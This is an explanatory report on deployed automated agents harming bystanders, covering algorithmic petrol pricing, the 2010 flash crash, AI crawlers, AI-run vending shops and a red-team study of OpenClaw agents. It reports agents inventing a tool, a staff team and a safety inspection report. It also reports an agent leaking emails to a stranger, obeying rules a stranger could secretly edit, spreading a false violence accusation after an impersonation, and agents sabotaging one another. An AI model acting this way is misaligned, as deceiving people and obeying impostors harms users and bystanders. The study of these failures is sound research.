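Payne doesn't expect governments to let a chatbot launch missiles, but he told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that models already advise human strategists. When models are used for advice, the inconsistency that Touchent and Jensen's team each found may matter more than the escalation in Payne's games. Two officers asking the same model the same question could receive different recommendations, and an officer who asked only once couldn't tell that the recommendation might vary.

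## What has been observed in deployed systems

Firms have used software with narrow objectives for years, and some of it has cost other people money. The cause of these losses is harder to identify than in an experiment, because nobody can rerun a real market with agents that give more weight to others' welfare. Harm can come from a narrow objective, bad design, or a stranger tricking the agent.

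### Petrol stations in Germany

In simulations, learning algorithms like those of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high by punishing price cuts. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this among German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available around 2017. German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, so a rival's software can detect a price cut almost at once.

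The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four markers in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

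A station with a good manager might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. Brand headquarters often help stations pay for new technology, and a brand's decision shouldn't depend on how good one station's manager is.

Adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The estimates changed as the study developed.

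| Version of the study | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margin | Rise where all local rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early working paper | – | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 | 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Final version | 20% | 15% | Almost 40% |

In the 2021 version of their working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank, in markets where two rival petrol stations both adopted pricing algorithms. Margins didn't change if only one of them did.

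Better forecasting doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations with no rivals and those whose rivals hadn't adopted. Two other results in the 2021 version suggest collusion. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which fits the slow learning seen in simulations. Stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

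However, the evidence is indirect. Adopters were identified partly by their fast reactions to rivals, so finding that they react fast is partly circular, though this doesn't explain why they matched only price cuts. The method for separating the effects of good managers from those of good software would also fail if brands changed their pricing policy in other ways when they introduced the software. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

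The study also does not show which software each station used, and this matters for deciding who is to blame. If rivals bought from the same supplier, the supplier may have designed the software to reduce competition between its customers. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, points out that a firm designs its own pricing algorithm to profit from using it, whereas a supplier profits from selling it and knows that copies of it will compete with each other. In Harrington's model, adopters charge more as their number grows only if they coordinated the decision to adopt. The German margins fit that pattern, but independent agents that learned to punish price cuts could also produce it. Harrington, who discloses that a defendant in a related lawsuit over hotel prices had retained him, wrote that no one had yet documented learning algorithms arriving at high prices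 on their own in a real market.

Station owners presumably wanted to maximise profit before 2017 too, so a narrow objective alone can't explain the rise. Stations became better at pursuing that objective, particularly at spotting and answering price cuts quickly. If the researchers' interpretation is right, this is the best field evidence that greater capability can make narrow objectives more harmful to third parties.

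Pricing software can also lower prices. In the 2021 version, stations without competitors charged slightly lower peak prices after adopting it. A study of US apartment rents, cited by Harrington, found that buildings with pricing software cut rents more in downturns than other buildings did. It also found that wider use of the software could raise rents for everyone, including tenants of buildings that didn't use it.

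### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, then recovered to end the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The official account is in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote together. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade press, sets out much of the sequence:

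1. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however fast that turned out to be.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they began to sell them again, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.
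3. Other programs bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
4. Buyers became scarce, so the high-frequency traders largely traded with one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The report calls this a "hot potato" effect.
5. At 2:45:28, the exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then stopped falling and began to recover.

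The selling program was part of a feedback loop because it sold faster when trading volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new buyers wanted to hold them. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm, which took account of price and time as well as volume, had taken more than five hours.

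The second stage of the crash, when many firms stopped trading individual shares, harmed bystanders. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but let those with smaller losses stand.

People still disagree about the cause of the crash. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single cause, since bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that some people in the industry found the official account unconvincing and thought the hot-potato trading might be a distraction from the real cause. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended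 to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but people also disagree about how much his orders mattered.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared records of individual trades on 6 May with those from the previous three days. It found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. On this evidence, rules that worked on an ordinary day had a different effect when selling was much heavier than usual. The programs apparently did not malfunction or become more aggressive.

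The crash is weaker evidence that selfish objectives are dangerous than it first appears. The selling program ignored the effect of its sales on other investors, but it also ignored the price its own firm received. A program designed only to get its owner a good price would have slowed its sales as the market fell, so a better-designed selfish objective might have prevented much of the damage. The high-frequency programs are stronger evidence, since each reduced its own risk by passing it to someone else. But these were simple programs that followed fixed rules, and their main advantage was speed, so the crash doesn't show whether agents able to reason about one another would have stopped sooner.

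### Crawlers and public websites

AI companies' crawlers, which download web pages in bulk to train models or answer questions, are a simpler case of harm to bystanders. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used to serve images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because automated programs (bots) were collecting its openly licensed images. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

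Together, these figures imply that a bot's page view generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. This is because people mostly read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also fetch pages that almost nobody reads, which Wikimedia has to serve from its main data centres. The figures cover all bots, including those run by search engines, so they overstate the share due to AI.

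With web crawlers, the link between a narrow objective and harm to others is fairly direct. Whoever runs the crawler gains something from an extra page, while the website's operator pays most of the cost of serving it. Competition adds to the load because rival companies each download the same pages. In the worst cases, the site goes offline and its readers lose access too, as with the small code-hosting sites that Willis and colleagues mention.

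A crawler's owner could fix most of this without giving the crawler any concern for others, by limiting how often it visits or paying for a bulk copy of the site. Many crawlers also aren't agents in any meaningful sense, since they follow links and save what they find. The choice to ignore the website's costs comes mostly from the people who set them up, and it would do just as much harm if the crawler were much simpler. More capable crawlers could cause more trouble by getting around websites' blocks, or less by working out which pages haven't changed and skipping them.

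### Shops that gave their stock away

The models that ran simulated vending machines lied to suppliers and withheld customers' refunds. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, did almost the opposite in *Project Vend*, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs in which it ran a real shop. For about a month in 2025, it managed a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

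It lost money, largely because it was too accommodating. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

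This is good evidence that telling an agent to make money doesn't necessarily make it ruthless, but it doesn't show how a better shopkeeper would behave, because a model that can't refuse requests for discounts is unlikely to organize a cartel. The instructions were also milder than those in Vending-Bench Arena. The customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the model and, unlike simulated customers, could complain to someone.

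Anthropic suggested at the time that models could learn to run businesses through reinforcement learning that rewards good commercial decisions. It later found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills had contributed to that model's dishonesty, so training models not to be too generous may also make them less honest. In the shop's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools largely stopped losing money, but customers could still talk them into bad deals.

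Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Six language models had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit. One agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay for it out of that credit.

These agents deceived people, though rarely for money. One running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling online shopping baskets and kept describing it in detail after an Andon Labs employee challenged the claim. Another, running on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team of four named people. When asked for the latest safety inspection report, which didn't exist, the same model made one up, including the finding that there were no fire hazards. Andon Labs says that practically every case of deception it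 found was an attempt to please a customer by making something up.

If the machine had been faulty, the invented inspection could have put everyone in the office at risk, including people who had never spoken to the agent. An agent can therefore endanger bystanders even when it isn't seeking profit. Satisfying the person asking is also a narrow aim when it ignores everyone else who will rely on the answer.

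Andon Labs saw no agent try to collect sensitive information about customers or resist being shut down. However, its staff approved every final purchase and monitored nearly all conversations with customers, so the agents had limited opportunity to do harm.

### Agents that obey whoever is talking

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents much more freedom. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools such as email and a computer's file system. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

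Several of the failures affected people other than the agent's owner:

- A researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent called Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied the senders and subjects of 124 messages, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
- Ash published an account of its first week's work that named six researchers without their consent.
- Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could secretly edit, then added a list of banned members. Ash removed people on the list from the Discord server.
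- After the two weeks, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told it that a named person was planning violence. The story was invented, but Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts.

Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a clear representation of whom the agent serves, whom its actions might affect and what it owes to each. They argue that without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully.

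In most of these cases, the agent caused harm by obeying someone it shouldn't have. An agent that cared only about its owner's interests would have had no reason to give a stranger other people's emails, so a narrower objective might have protected the senders. But it would have protected them only as long as their interests matched the owner's, and the agent would have helped sell the emails if the owner had wanted to.

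The account that named six researchers is different, because nobody tricked Ash into publishing it. This looks more like indifference, since Ash reported its work without taking into account that the people it named might object. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. It could respond to someone's interests once that person raised them, but many bystanders can't do so. For example, a wheelchair user who finds a delivery van on the pavement may have no way to contact the agent that parked it there.

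The agents also refused some harmful requests. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. An agent that was asked to post a disguised message decoded it, found instructions for other agents to send out identifying data and spread false information, and declined to post it.

These findings can't be used to estimate how often agents harm people in ordinary use. The researchers were looking for failures, and they deliberately let strangers talk to the agents, which OpenClaw's security guidance advises against. They wanted to prove that such failures can happen, and one example of each is enough for that.

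### When deployed agents meet

Few of these cases involve language-model agents with conflicting objectives, the situation tested in most of the simulations. When deployed agents did meet, they mostly got along. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, two agents ran the shop under a third that acted as chief executive, and in months of work neither tried to overrule it. The main problem was that the agents encouraged each other to use increasingly grandiose language. During a delay over refunds, the chief executive wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless tasks.

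In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent warned another that a researcher was using the same trick on both of them, and the second agreed to be more careful. Two other agents were told to answer each other's messages and did so for about an hour at their owner's expense. But the agents in both studies had little to compete over. The shop agents worked for the same business, and the laboratory agents rarely acted without instructions from a person.

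Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment in which three agents with incompatible tasks sabotaged one another's work. It doesn't describe the original incident or say how often such behaviour occurs or whether anyone lost work. The experiment therefore has some basis in real use, but the rates at which its agents used force or reached a truce can't be used to estimate how often this happens outside the laboratory.

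Anthropic says that true multi-agent systems are still in their infancy and that it is very uncertain how they will behave at scale. But agents already meet in large numbers on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which Shapira and colleagues report registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. To judge whether a narrow objective caused a conflict between two agents, an investigator would need both sets of instructions, a record of what each agent did, and a measure of what others lost. Shapira and colleagues published their agents' conversations in full, but companies whose agents clash have little reason to do the same, especially if the records would show that a customer or competitor was harmed.
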